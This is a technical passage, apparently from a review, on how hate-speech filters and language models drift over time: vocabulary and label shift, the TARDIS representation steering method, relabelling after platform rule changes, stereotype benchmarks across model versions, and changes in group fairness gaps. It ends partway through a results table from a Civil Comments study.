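If recall has fallen, the next thing to check is whether the vocabulary has changed. The familiarity score and the Jaccard coefficient take into account which words occur in each period, but not how often. *No Time Like the Present* also ranked the words in each four-month block of newspaper comments by prominence and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This can detect a change in the use of a word like *mask*, which people used before the pandemic but far more often during it. The correlation fell as the blocks got further apart, and it was notably low for the pandemic block, where the classifiers also did badly.

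A list of new words is easier to act on than a single number. In January and February 2020, the most common new word in the newspaper comments was *kemmerich*, a German politician's name, with 227 uses. The next most common were *hanau*, the site of a racist shooting, and *corona*, with 123 each. Some of the other new words may be commenters' usernames, which an operator would want to remove before drawing conclusions.

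None of these measures shows that the new words caused the mistakes. To test that, the operator can compare recall on hateful posts with and without those words. Swapping names is a more direct test. If the filter misses "The Larkfield lot should be driven out of town" but flags the same sentence with the name of a hostel that was in the news in 2021, the unfamiliar name is the cause.

### Old words with new meanings

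Word counts miss insults that reuse an existing word. Di Bonaventura and colleagues' test words include such "semantic" neologisms, which give an existing spelling a new meaning, as when *ice* refers to a petrol or diesel vehicle.

McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection*, tried to detect such changes between 2019 and 2020. They represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. They computed one set of vectors from 226,275 tweets from 2019 and another from 364,708 tweets from 2020, then aligned the sets and measured how far each word's vector had moved.

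To check the method, they used dictionaries and slang sites to compile 21 words whose offensive use had increased, including *karen*, *simp*, *snowflake*, *gammon* and *beta*. They matched each with a stable word of similar frequency. All the 2019 uses of *beta* were inoffensive and mostly about software, while eight of the 2020 uses were insults. They were looking for words that had gained or lost an offensive meaning, but this list contains only gains. Some, such as *snowflake* and *gammon*, were already insults before 2019, so the list partly reflects growing use rather than new meanings.

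The method's change score is useful for deciding which words to look at first, but not for deciding which ones have changed. The changed words scored higher on average (0.60 against 0.49), and a threshold of 0.5 found 87% of them without wrongly picking any of the stable words. However, the median score across the rest of the vocabulary was 0.52, so more than half of all other words would also pass the threshold.

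McGillivray and colleagues then added the change scores to a classifier trained on 13,240 labelled tweets, mostly from 2019. Its macro F1 on tweets from 2020 rose from 90 to 91, matching a classifier trained on a much larger set from 2020. But they had also added a feature based on the length of offensive words, so the extra point may not come from the change scores. The original classifier had also aged little, since even training on the newer data gave a score only one point higher.

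The error analysis suggests that harmless uses of words associated with offence caused more mistakes than gaps in the word list. Two annotators agreed on the cause of 178 of the 297 mistakes. In 96 cases the tweet used such a word harmlessly, and in 20 cases an offensive word was missing from the list.

Many such words keep their old meaning and add a new one. For *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) collected 21,263 entries from nine lists of abusive words and reduced them to 19 that have both a harmless and a derogatory sense. They required each word to occur in newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. They used a language model to help with the selection, but gave it only the dictionary definitions, not the words, because such models tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive.

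Most word lists don't distinguish senses, so a filter that relies on them flags weather reports containing *snowflake*. Each of McGillivray and colleagues' vectors averages all of a word's uses, so a few dozen insults among thousands of weather reports barely change it. Some derogatory senses in Franzese and colleagues' list may be older than they appear, because newspapers rarely printed insults. The list's modern posts also come mostly from extremist forums. For an operator, the most reliable check is to read 50 posts from each year for every suspicious word.

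### Moving the model's representations in time

Retraining is the usual response to vocabulary shift, but Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TARDIS*, tried to compensate for both vocabulary shift and label shift without changing any of the model's parameters. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called a representation. TARDIS averages these lists over texts from the test period and subtracts the average over texts from the training period. The difference is the steering vector v. The program then changes the representation h of every new text to

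h + αv.

A positive α moves the text further towards the test period, and a negative α moves it back towards the training period. Between 100 and 200 unlabelled texts are enough to compute v.

A simplified example with one number per post shows why both directions can help. Suppose harmless posts average 0, hateful posts average 4, and the filter flags anything above 2. If the share of hateful posts falls from 30% to 10%, the overall average falls from 1.2 to 0.4, so v is −0.8. With α = 1, a borderline post at 2.5 moves to 1.7 and the filter no longer flags it, which is sensible now that hate is rarer. Now suppose the shares stay the same but a new subject raises every post by 1. Then v is +1, and α = −1 moves the posts back to the range the filter was trained on.

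Shin and colleagues tested this explanation by isolating each shift. For label shift, they used test texts from the training period, so that the vocabulary stayed the same, and removed more and more texts of one class. A positive α helped more as the class shares became more unequal. For vocabulary shift, they used texts from other periods but kept the class shares the same as in training, much as Ushio and Camacho-Collados balanced their training sets. A negative α could then raise accuracy.

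The main experiments used versions of T5, a language model with 60 million parameters, each fine-tuned on a single period. The tasks were to identify which of two AI conferences published a paper, which political party a tweet's author belonged to, and which of three news organisations published an article. The table gives average accuracy on texts from all periods together.

| Task | Class shares over time | α | No steering | Steering with the true date | Steering with an estimated date |
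|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference (2009–2020) | Changed a lot | 1 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| Party (2015–2020) | Changed a lot | 3 | 69.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| News publisher (2012–2016) | Balanced | −2 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 79.3 |

The signs of α fit the explanation. Gains tended to be larger when the training and test periods were far apart, and the largest gain for any combination of periods was 19.2%. But the average gain was around two points for the first two tasks and half a point for the third. The news test set has about 1,065 articles, so half a point is about five articles.

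For the last column, a second model predicted the period of each text, and the program mixed the steering vectors according to the predicted probabilities. Although only 39% to 45% of the predictions were correct, the results were about as good as with the true dates. Vectors for a year between two known years also worked, but extending a vector beyond the known years sometimes reduced accuracy drastically.

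A larger T5 gave similar results. With GPT-2, the conference and party results were similar, but the news result was quite different. Shin and colleagues suspect that vocabulary shift is harder to correct in models of that type. The evidence for a negative α is therefore weaker than the evidence for a positive one. Shin and colleagues also used labelled validation texts to choose α, so the full procedure still needs labels.

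For label shift, the method appears to achieve much the same result as Saerens and colleagues' simpler correction, but Shin and colleagues do not compare the two. The method is also harder to use when both shifts happen together. In the example above, the combined change in the average would be −0.8 + 1 = 0.2, and this small vector would hide two larger changes that need opposite corrections. That could easily happen on the forum, where hate became rarer and new subjects appeared.

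### Labelling old posts again

Steering cannot correct for a change in the rules, because v contains no information about labels. To look for concept shift, the operator can take 500 posts from 2021 and have one group of today's annotators label them under the 2021 rules and another group label them under the current rules. If the first group's labels differ from the originals on 40 posts and the second group's differ on 75, the 40 differences come from ordinary disagreement and any change in norms, and the additional 35 come mainly from the new rules.

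Without the first comparison, the operator might mistake old errors for concept shift. *Digital Guardians* (2025) describes how researchers reviewed 313 labels in a set of 1,592 German newspaper comments. They applied the set's original guidelines and left only 112 of the labels unchanged. They did this after looking at classifiers' individual predictions, so the 313 labels were probably more doubtful than average.

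Changes in norms are harder to establish. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) brings together labels for online news comments from 2017, 2022 and 2023. But the annotators were different each time, and in 2023 they were experts who labelled only 50 comments. A difference between years could therefore reflect who did the labelling rather than a change in norms. The operator can reduce this problem by recruiting similar annotators each time, or by asking some of the original ones to label the same comments again.

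### When a platform rewrites its rules

Changes in rules, unlike changes in norms, have exact dates. On 7 January 2025, Meta replaced the hate speech policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads with one on "hateful conduct". The change log in Meta's *Hateful Conduct* shows the old and new wording together:

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gay or transgender people are mentally ill | Banned | Allowed |
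| A transgender person is an "it" | Banned by name | No longer listed |
| "I hate" followed by a protected group | Banned by name | No longer listed, though a general ban on "expressions of contempt" remains |
| Black people are farm equipment | Banned by name | Still banned by name |
| Holocaust denial | Banned by name | Still banned by name |

*Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) lists more changes, such as new permission to argue that women should not hold certain military, police or teaching jobs. It also lists the farm-equipment comparison as now allowed, but The Independent noticed that Meta had only moved the ban on it to another part of the policy. A program that compares two versions line by line can easily make the same mistake, so a person has to read the whole policy before changing any labels.

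The Independent also notes that the public policy only summarises the more detailed rules moderators follow, which Meta usually keeps secret, so outsiders can't tell how moderators now treat "I hate" posts. No published study appears to have labelled the same posts under both versions of the policy, so the share of labels the rewrite would change is unknown. It would be small in a random sample, where few posts mention these groups, and much larger in a set collected by searching for posts about gender or sexuality.

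Datasets can preserve old rules for a long time. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) describes 540,000 tweets, all from 21 September 2022, that annotators labelled according to Twitter's policy at the time. A filter trained on them would learn that policy and that day's topics.

Some changes leave no public record. The labels on the German newspaper's comments were its moderators' decisions, and *No Time Like the Present* mentions that a manager could tell moderators to reject fewer comments. To the researchers, the effect of such an instruction would have looked like the classifier ageing. The forum's operator can prevent this confusion by recording the version of the rules, and any instructions to moderators, with every label.

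## Measuring stereotypes in language models from successive periods

Correcting the labels does not change what the language model learned about groups of people from its pretraining text. A model pretrained on 2019 text may still carry that year's stereotypes, and its successor may carry others. Researchers usually look for such stereotypes with pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which fits a stereotype.

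### From a sentence pair to a score

Most of this work uses two collections of sentence pairs. CrowS-Pairs (2020) contains 1,508 pairs written by crowd workers in the United States, covering nine kinds of bias. The two sentences in a pair differ in the group they describe, as in "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". StereoSet, which Nadeem and colleagues built at about the same time, keeps the group and changes the description. Its public part has 2,106 such pairs about race, gender, religion and profession.

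To find out which sentence a masked model favours, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Unmasking the Mask*, proposed a score called AULA (All Unmasked Likelihood with Attention weights). The program gives the model the whole sentence, with no blanks, and records the probability that the model assigns to each token in its own place. The model can't simply copy the tokens, because it compresses the sentence into lists of numbers on the way and loses some information. For a sentence S with n tokens,

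AULA(S) = (1/n) Σ αᵢ log P(wᵢ | S),

where αᵢ is the average attention that the model pays to token wᵢ, so that words like *the* count for less. Here is an invented example:

| Token | Attention weight | Probability in "Old people drive badly" | Probability in "Young people drive badly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old / Young | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| people | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| drive | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
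| badly | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| AULA | | −0.028 | −0.037 |

The sentence about old people has the higher score, so this pair counts as a preference for the stereotype. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype. A model with no systematic preference would do so in about half the pairs and score about 50. A bias score above 50 means the model leans towards stereotypes, and one below 50 means it leans against them. The size of the difference within a pair doesn't matter, so a pair whose scores differ by 0.009 counts as much as one whose scores differ by 0.9.

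Older scores hide some of the words and have the model predict them, which favours common words. In one of Kaneko and Bollegala's examples, BERT's older score was higher for "All people from Morocco are pizza" than for the same sentence with "thieves", while AULA, a newer score, ranked the pizza sentence last. On StereoSet's gender pairs, switching from the older formula to AULA lowers RoBERTa-large's score from 73 to 54.

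*In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý, 2023) questions whether 50 should be the target score. A person who chose the stereotype half the time would probably seem biased to most people.

### Two and a half years of Twitter models

*Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data* (Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados, 2024) tests whether models become more biased as they are trained on more social media text. It applies AULA to the quarterly Twitter models from March 2020 to September 2022, a series that Loureiro and colleagues started. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the quarters, and the number of pairs used to calculate each score.

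| Kind of bias | Pairs | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CrowS-Pairs, overall** | 1,508 | 45.9 | 1.4 |
| Race and skin colour | 516 | 38.5 | 5.8 |
| Sexual orientation | 84 | 62.6 | 5.4 |
| Religion | 105 | 42.9 | 5.3 |
| Gender | 262 | 48.6 | 2.2 |
| Nationality | 159 | 42.4 | 1.9 |
| **StereoSet, overall** | 2,106 | 57.2 | 1.1 |
| Religion | 79 | 56.0 | 4.8 |
| Gender | 255 | 58.0 | 2.5 |
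| Race | 962 | 56.3 | 1.0 |

The overall scores hardly changed, though some of their component scores changed a lot. Zhou and colleagues conclude that bias stayed relatively stable overall and that relying on an overall score alone can be misleading. The overall scores were stable partly because opposite changes cancelled out. On CrowS-Pairs, the scores for race and sexual orientation had a correlation of −0.81, so one tended to fall when the other rose.

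The overall score also hides changes in categories with few pairs. The religion score on StereoSet rose from 51 to 63, the most striking change in the study, but religion supplies only 79 of the 2,106 pairs, so this rise lifts the overall score by less than half a point.

The rise in the religion score from 51 to 63 is hard to interpret because it rests on only 79 pairs. It means that the model favoured the stereotype in about 50 pairs instead of 40. If the 79 pairs are a sample of the sentences people might have written about religion, a score near 50 has a standard error of 5.6 points, and other sentences might have shown a smaller rise or none. The change in the race score on CrowS-Pairs is harder to dismiss as sampling error, because one standard deviation there corresponds to about 30 pairs.

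### Bias in the tweets

Zhou and colleagues also looked for bias in the tweets from each quarter. They collected the tweets that mention a group, or names typical of it, and had a sentiment classifier label each one positive, negative or neutral. The negativity score leaves out the neutral tweets:

negativity = 100 × negative tweets / (positive tweets + negative tweets).

If 620 tweets with women's names are negative and 380 are positive, the score is 62. Zhou and colleagues treat 50 as unbiased here too, but this score could also mean that people on Twitter complain a lot about everything. The difference between groups is more informative. In every quarter, the score was between 58 and 64 for the 50 most popular American girls' names and between 29 and 33 for the boys' names.

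To check whether chance could explain the changes between quarters, the researchers drew five random samples, each a fifth of the tweets from January to March 2020. The samples' scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 for women's names and 0.19 for men's, compared with 2.03 and 0.84 across the quarters. Random variation in the choice of tweets is therefore much too small to explain the changes.

The paper doesn't explain a discrepancy in its published numbers. In the main analysis, men's names score 30.2 for the first quarter of 2020. In the five samples from that quarter, they score about 60, just below the women's 62. A random fifth of several million tweets can't differ from the whole by 30 points, so one set of figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation. If the samples are right, the lasting gap between men and women is about two points instead of thirty. The figures for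 women's names agree in both places, so the finding that their score changed over time is more reliable.

The sentiment classifier may also distort the results. It is itself a RoBERTa model trained on tweets, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that some sentiment classifiers are biased, especially about race. If this one tends to score neutral tweets as negative when they contain a woman's name, it would inflate the gap in every quarter. But a constant error would not explain why the women's score fell to 58 in June 2021 and later recovered. Putting different names into the same sentences, as Dixon and colleagues did with identity words, would measure this error.

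Names are also an imperfect stand-in for attitudes. The list of girls' names includes Charlotte, Madison and Victoria, which are also cities, and one negative news story about a famous Olivia could raise the score for that quarter. The scores for typically Black and typically White names both fell between June 2020 and June 2021 and rose from December 2021. This looks more like a change in Twitter's general mood than in how people wrote about either group.

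The models' scores did not simply follow the tweets. The racial bias score on CrowS-Pairs had a different trend from the negativity associated with both sets of names, and it was anti-stereotypical in nearly every quarter. Tweets mentioning Christians and tweets mentioning Jews were both largely negative, but the models' CrowS-Pairs scores for religion were also anti-stereotypical. The study therefore can't attribute a change in a model's score to a change in what people tweeted.

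### Is the bias stable, or only the score?

Loureiro and colleagues' training method could itself keep the scores flat. Each update in 2020 and 2021 added only about 4% to the tweets the model had already been trained on. Even if prejudice on Twitter had changed sharply in one quarter, the new tweets would have had to outweigh everything the model had learned before to change the scores.

The small size of the updates can't be the whole explanation, because small updates did change other predictions, such as the word before *vaccinated*. But millions of people were tweeting about vaccination in almost identical words, while any one stereotype appears in few tweets and is worded in many ways.

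Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, avoided this problem by training a separate copy of the same language model on each decade's books. They used 593 bestselling novels from the 1950s to the 2010s and did this with three models, Llama 3, Mixtral and Gemini. They then had every copy complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", 50 times each, and used GPT-4 to sort the answers by group. In a check of 50 cases, GPT-4 sorted 46 correctly.

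The differences were much clearer than in the Twitter series. Women's share of leadership roles rose from 8% in the 1950s copies to 22% in the 2010s copies. References to same-sex relationships rose from 0% to 10% between the 1980s and the 2000s, and negative portrayals of Islam rose from 26% to 38% in the 2000s. Madhusudan and colleagues attribute the biases mainly to the books, not to the original models.

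Their study also covers seven decades instead of two and a half years, uses novels instead of tweets, and counts free completions instead of comparing pairs, so the training method may not be the reason for the clearer trend. A fairer test would take the Twitter model from the end of 2019 and train a separate copy on each quarter. Repeating each training run would also help, because some of the change in the race or religion results could come from randomness in training, and nobody has measured how much. Zhou and colleagues measured how much chance affects the tweets, but the cost of training kept them from doing the same for the models.

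The comparison also covers a much longer period, with a series of RoBERTa models trained on American English from 1810 to 2000, one for each decade. Most scores varied more than in the Twitter series. The standard deviation was 12.7 for sexual orientation on CrowS-Pairs, for example, and 3.6 for the overall CrowS-Pairs score. But the overall StereoSet score had a standard deviation of 1.11 over those 190 years, practically the same as the 1.09 for 2020 to 2022.

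A flat score on StereoSet is weak evidence of stable bias. American prejudices very likely changed more between slavery and the end of the twentieth century than during the pandemic, but the overall score doesn't show this, so it probably barely responds to such changes. StereoSet's sentences date from around 2020 and describe the stereotypes that people thought of then. A model trained on text from 1850 or 2026 may have learned prejudices that none of them mention.

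### Problems with the pairs

The same Twitter models score as biased against stereotypes about race, religion and gender on CrowS-Pairs, but towards them on StereoSet. Zhou and colleagues point out that the race pairs in CrowS-Pairs concentrate on skin colour, which may explain the difference for race.

Poor test sentences are another possible cause. For the *CrowS-Pairs* paper, crowd workers checked samples from both collections and approved 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62% of the StereoSet ones. Blodgett and colleagues applied stricter criteria in 2021 and, according to Pikuliak and colleagues, found only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs samples admissible and problems in as many as 94% of the StereoSet ones. For example, one StereoSet item is about Norway's very cold climate rather than a prejudice.

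Pikuliak and colleagues argue that the method lacks a control group, which better sentences would not fix. They rewrote StereoSet's gender pairs so that each described the other sex. RoBERTa chose the supposedly stereotypical word in 71% of the original pairs and in 64% of the rewritten ones, where the stereotype should not apply. Across pairs, its preferences in the two versions had a correlation of 0.95. The model seems to choose mostly for reasons other than the stereotype, one of which is that some words are more common.

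A test with CrowS-Pairs gave a similar result. If a model prefers "Women are weak" to "Men are weak" because of a stereotype, the preference should disappear when both sentences say "aren't weak". In the test, the preference hardly changed, although the test was small and had wide error margins.

These experiments used the older formulas, so AULA may do better. If word frequency still somewhat affects AULA, a score could change over time merely because people used a word like *Muslim* or *Asian* more often in some months.

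Pikuliak and colleagues suggest subtracting the control group's score from the original one. If a model gives "Women are weak" a log-probability 0.5 higher than "Women are strong", and the corresponding difference for men is 0.3, only the remaining 0.2 counts as bias against women. In their English data this measure was still positive on average, so the models appear to be biased. But it agreed with the older scores on the direction of bias for only 54% to 64% of individual samples. They don't recommend using the existing scores to measure bias.

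### Later models and other tests

Studies from 2025 and 2026 that compare successive commercial or open models don't find a steady improvement. *AfriStereo* (2025) tested eleven models on stereotypes about Africans and found a significant preference for the stereotypes in nine of them. The models from 2023 and 2024 were about as biased as those from 2019 to 2022, or more so. A small version of Llama 3.2 had the highest ratio of stereotypical choices, 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the much older GPT-2 Large.

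*When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) had OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 invent people, then measured how strongly traits were associated with a person's name, gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The associations strengthened and weakened from one version to the next, and often rebounded in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

The answer also depends on how openly a test measures bias. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) compared four OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Explicit bias fell with each advance, but implicit bias, seen in the decisions of simulated people, persisted or grew. A likely reason is that developers train newer models to avoid openly prejudiced answers. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten large models with multiple-choice questions and story openings built from the same material, and the two tests produced inconsistent results.

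None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the period. GPT-5 differs from GPT-3.5 in size, training method and safety training as well as in the age of its training text. The Twitter series is less representative of current models but better suited to this question, because its models differ in little besides the tweets they were trained on.

### Stereotype scores and a filter's mistakes

Even apart from these uncertainties, a stereotype score is probably a weak predictor of which groups the finished filter will treat unfairly. The score measures which sentence the model assigns a higher probability, while the filter classifies posts as hateful or not. Fine-tuning also adds associations unrelated to the language model's stereotypes, such as the one between Dunmore's name and hate.

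Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, tested 19 language models for a link between bias in the model and bias in a classifier built from it. They computed two bias scores for each model, one from distances between word representations and one from the probabilities the model assigned to words that could fill a blank. They then fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments and measured how unevenly false alarms fell on different groups. If the scores were useful, models with more uneven scores would also have more uneven false alarms. The table gives the correlations.

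| Score of the language model | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between word representations | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0.28 |
| Probabilities of words in a blank | 0.26 | −0.37 | −0.37 |

On a second task, hate-speech detection, the correlation for race and the blank-filling score was 0.73, and the others were between −0.38 and 0.23. Choosing words that matched the classifier's task raised most of the correlations for the first score, but they remained modest. Cao and colleagues tested StereoSet only against text that the models generated, and found no significant correlation either.

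Similar results came from older models that give each word a single fixed vector. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) advises testing applications directly. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis after making sure that both measurements concerned the same bias. The scores then correlated moderately to highly with mistakes in working out whom a pronoun refers to, but little or not at all with bias in hate-speech detection, so the link evidently depends on the task. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports that, across five fine-tuned models, CrowS-Pairs correlated less with bias in predicting occupations from short biographies than some other measures did.

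Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, partly disagree. They suspected that earlier studies had missed the link because the test comments mentioned some groups more often, and in more toxic contexts, than others. They therefore swapped identity words so that every group appeared in the same sentences. Higher CrowS-Pairs scores consistently went with larger error gaps on this balanced test set but not on the original one, and StereoSet gave inconsistent results. The objection is good, but the study compared only three language models, far too few to establish a correlation. Testing nineteen models on a balanced test set would be a much better experiment.

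Another way to test the link is to reduce the bias in the language model and see whether the classifier improves. Elsafoury and colleagues tried this with a technique that removes information about gender, race or religion from the model's representations, and in most cases the error gaps did not shrink. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, likewise conclude that correcting the pretrained model may not help and that choosing the fine-tuning data carefully is more promising. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports more success, including with hate-speech and toxicity classifiers. However, the researchers first fine-tuned the language model to reduce specific biases already known to affect such tasks, rather than to lower a general stereotype score.

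Pretraining can still do harm. Feng and colleagues' partisan models made different mistakes about different groups after fine-tuning on identical labels. Steed and colleagues found that simple changes to how often words occurred together in the labelled data had no effect on a pretrained model, so there is a limit to what changing that data can fix. A single stereotype score, however, is a poor measure of how the language model affects the classifier built on it.

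Zhou and colleagues did not build any classifiers from the quarterly models, so it is unknown whether the rise from 51 to 63 on religion would have changed any moderation decisions. The forum's operator could find out by fine-tuning one filter from the old language model and another from the new one, using the same labels, and reading the posts about religion on which the two disagree. This would take less work than improving the score.

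## Measuring whether errors become more unequal between groups

Reading the posts on which two filters disagree shows how changing the language model affects one group. To find out whether a filter already in use is becoming less fair, the operator has to count its mistakes separately for each group every few months. Hardly anyone has published such counts for toxicity or hate speech, and the best series covers 2015 to 2017.

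### Three gaps

Almuzaini, Pennock and Bhatt (2022), in *ABCinML*, use three measures of unequal treatment. For two groups, A and B, they are

flagging gap = |P(flagged | A) − P(flagged | B)|,

true-positive gap = |P(flagged | hateful, A) − P(flagged | hateful, B)|,

false-positive gap = |P(flagged | harmless, A) − P(flagged | harmless, B)|.

A gap in the true positive rate (recall) means that the filter catches a smaller share of the abuse aimed at one group than at the other. A false-positive gap means that it flags a larger share of the harmless posts by or about one group. The flagging gap is the easiest to monitor because it needs no labels, but it is the hardest to interpret because one group may attract more hate.

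Such gaps are still large in recent systems. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, caught 85.1% of hateful texts about religion but only 73.0% of those about sexuality, a 12-point gap in true positive rate despite a good overall F1 of 85.5. On news comments, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found false positive rates up to 3.6 times as high when a comment mentioned an identity group. Both papers measured the gaps at a single point in time, so they can't show whether the gaps are growing.

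### A news event that concerns one group

Drift can most clearly widen a gap between groups when an event fills the posts about one group with new words, as the COVID-19 pandemic did with posts about East Asians. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, trained one RoBERTa classifier on Wikipedia comments and another on the Founta tweets, all written before the pandemic. They tested both on two sets of pandemic tweets.

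In one set, 85% of the abusive tweets were explicit, meaning a reader could recognise the abuse without knowing anything about COVID-19. In the other, only 8% were explicit, and a typical abusive tweet was "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus". The third classifier in the table trained on tweets from the mostly implicit set.

| Training posts | F1 on mostly explicit abuse | F1 on mostly implicit abuse |
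|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, before the pandemic | 69 | 27 |
| Founta tweets, before the pandemic | 65 | 29 |
| Pandemic tweets about East Asians | 66 | 74 |

The older classifiers did as well as the newer one on insults and swearing, which had not changed much, but failed on abuse that depended on the new vocabulary. Nghiem and Morstatter (2021) also found in *Stop Asian Hate!* that established detectors systematically missed some of this hate speech.

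Part of the 45-point difference probably comes from the labelling rules. The implicit set counts hostility towards any "East Asian entity", which can include a government, as abuse, whereas Wikipedia's annotators judged toxicity in general. Nejadgholi and colleagues also did not test the classifiers on abuse of other groups from the same months, so they measured a loss for one group rather than a gap between groups. But if recall for the other groups stayed roughly the same, the true-positive gap must have widened a lot.

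Statistics for the whole stream of posts can miss such a change. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared comments from 2017 with earlier ones, all from Civil Comments, a platform that hosted readers' comments for news sites. Its measure of overall change in the text, based on short strings of letters, was 0.08, below the alarm threshold of 0.30. Yet the share of comments that attacked someone's identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points, and the share that were toxic and missed by the classifier by 1.2 points.

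These increases would be smaller in ordinary traffic, where toxic comments are rarer. The published recall and miss figures imply that half of the 2017 test comments were toxic, compared with about 8% of all Civil Comments. Xin and colleagues do not say which groups the missed comments attacked.

### A change in the mix of posts

The gap between groups' flagging rates can grow even when the filter's error rates stay the same for every group, because a group's flagging rate also depends on its share of hateful posts. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) analyzes label shift that happens separately in each group: hate becomes more or less common within the group, while the hateful and harmless posts themselves look the same as before.

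Suppose the forum's filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% for both A and B, and that 10% of the posts about each group are hateful. It flags 12.5% of the posts about each. Then the hateful share of posts about A drops to 2%, while the share for B stays at 10%. The filter now flags 6.5% of posts about A and 12.5% of posts about B, a gap of 6 percentage points, although the gaps in recall and false positive rate are still zero. Precision now differs too, at 25% for A and 64% for B.

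Asiaee and Aryan prove that if a filter is better than guessing for both groups and flags them at equal rates at one time, it will still do so after such a shift only if the changes in the two groups' shares of hateful posts happen to cancel out. An operator who has promised equal flagging rates would therefore have to keep adjusting the thresholds, while one who has promised equal error rates would not, at least under this kind of shift.

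The operator can therefore diagnose a change in much the same way as for the whole filter. If only the flagging gap has changed, the share of posts that are hateful has probably changed in at least one group. If the error gaps have changed by more than chance would explain, the operator should look for new words or subjects in the posts about one group.

### Following a gap over time

Suppose the forum has equal numbers of harmless posts about A and B, and the operator measures the false positive rate for each group in two different years.

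| | Group A | Group B | Both together | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8% | 10% | 9% | 2 points |
| 2024 | 9% | 16% | 12.5% | 7 points |

An operator who watched only the overall rate would see it rise by 3.5 points and might blame a difficult year, even though nearly all of the rise fell on group B. If B accounted for only 5% of the harmless posts, the overall rate would rise by 1.25 points, from 8.1% to 9.35%, and the gap would still grow from 2 to 7 points. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) gives a similar example about predicting incomes, in which women under 36 in the private sector start to earn more. The classifier gets much worse for them, but its overall accuracy hardly changes.

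With more than two periods, the operator needs a way to summarise the series. If Δᵢ is the gap in period i and there are N periods, Almuzaini and colleagues propose

largest gap = max Δᵢ,

average change = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ − Δᵢ₋₁|, summed from the second period on,

largest jump = max |Δᵢ − Δᵢ₋₁|.

If the gaps in four successive quarters are 2, 3, 7 and 6 points, the largest gap is 7 and the largest jump is 4. The average change is 1.5, because the formula divides the sum of the changes, 6, by the number of quarters. Dividing by the number of changes, 3, would give 2, which is easier to interpret.

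None of the three measures shows which group is worse off. If the filter is 5 points harsher on A in one quarter and 5 points harsher on B in the next, the gap is 5 points both times and the measured change is zero, even though B's rate minus A's has changed by 10 points. It is therefore safer to record this signed difference along with both rates.

Chance affects gaps more than overall scores, because each gap combines the sampling errors of two smaller samples. With 1,000 harmless posts about each group in each year, the rise from 2 to 7 points has a standard error of about 2 points. With 200 posts, the standard error is over 4 points, and the rise could easily be noise. The true-positive gap is even noisier because hateful posts are rare. With 50 hateful posts about each group and a recall of 80%, its standard error is 8 points. The largest gap in a long series will often be due to chance.

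### Civil Comments, month by month

Almuzaini and colleagues applied these measures to 60,287 dated comments from Civil Comments, written between 2015 and 2017. The platform published its comments when it closed, and annotators rated each comment's toxicity and noted which identities it mentioned. The two groups are defined by the gender that a comment mentions, not by who wrote it. The classifier is a logistic regression that takes as input 100 numbers representing the words of each comment.

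They compared four strategies. One trains the classifier once and never corrects it for bias. Another also trains it once, but gives the training comments weights that remove the link between gender and toxicity. For each combination of group and label, the weight is

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

Suppose that 500 comments are about women and 500 are about men, and that 100 of the 1,000 are toxic, 70 of them about women. If toxicity were unrelated to gender, 50 of the toxic comments would be about women. Each toxic comment about women therefore gets a weight of 50/70 = 0.71, and each toxic comment about men gets 50/30 = 1.67.

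The next strategy retrains the classifier every month on all the comments so far, with new weights. The last does the same but tries to correct for next month's comments in advance. It forecasts the proportions of each group and label with a moving average over five months, calculates a set of weights from the forecast, and mixes them with the current weights:

weight used = α × current weight + (1 − α) × forecast weight.

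For the comments, α was 0, so only the forecast counted. The table gives averages over the months, in percentage points except for AUC. The last two columns appear to refer to the flagging gap.

| Strategy | AUC | Flagging gap | True-positive gap | False-positive gap | Largest gap | Largest jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once, not corrected | 0.749 | 12.1 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 17.9 | 10.9 |
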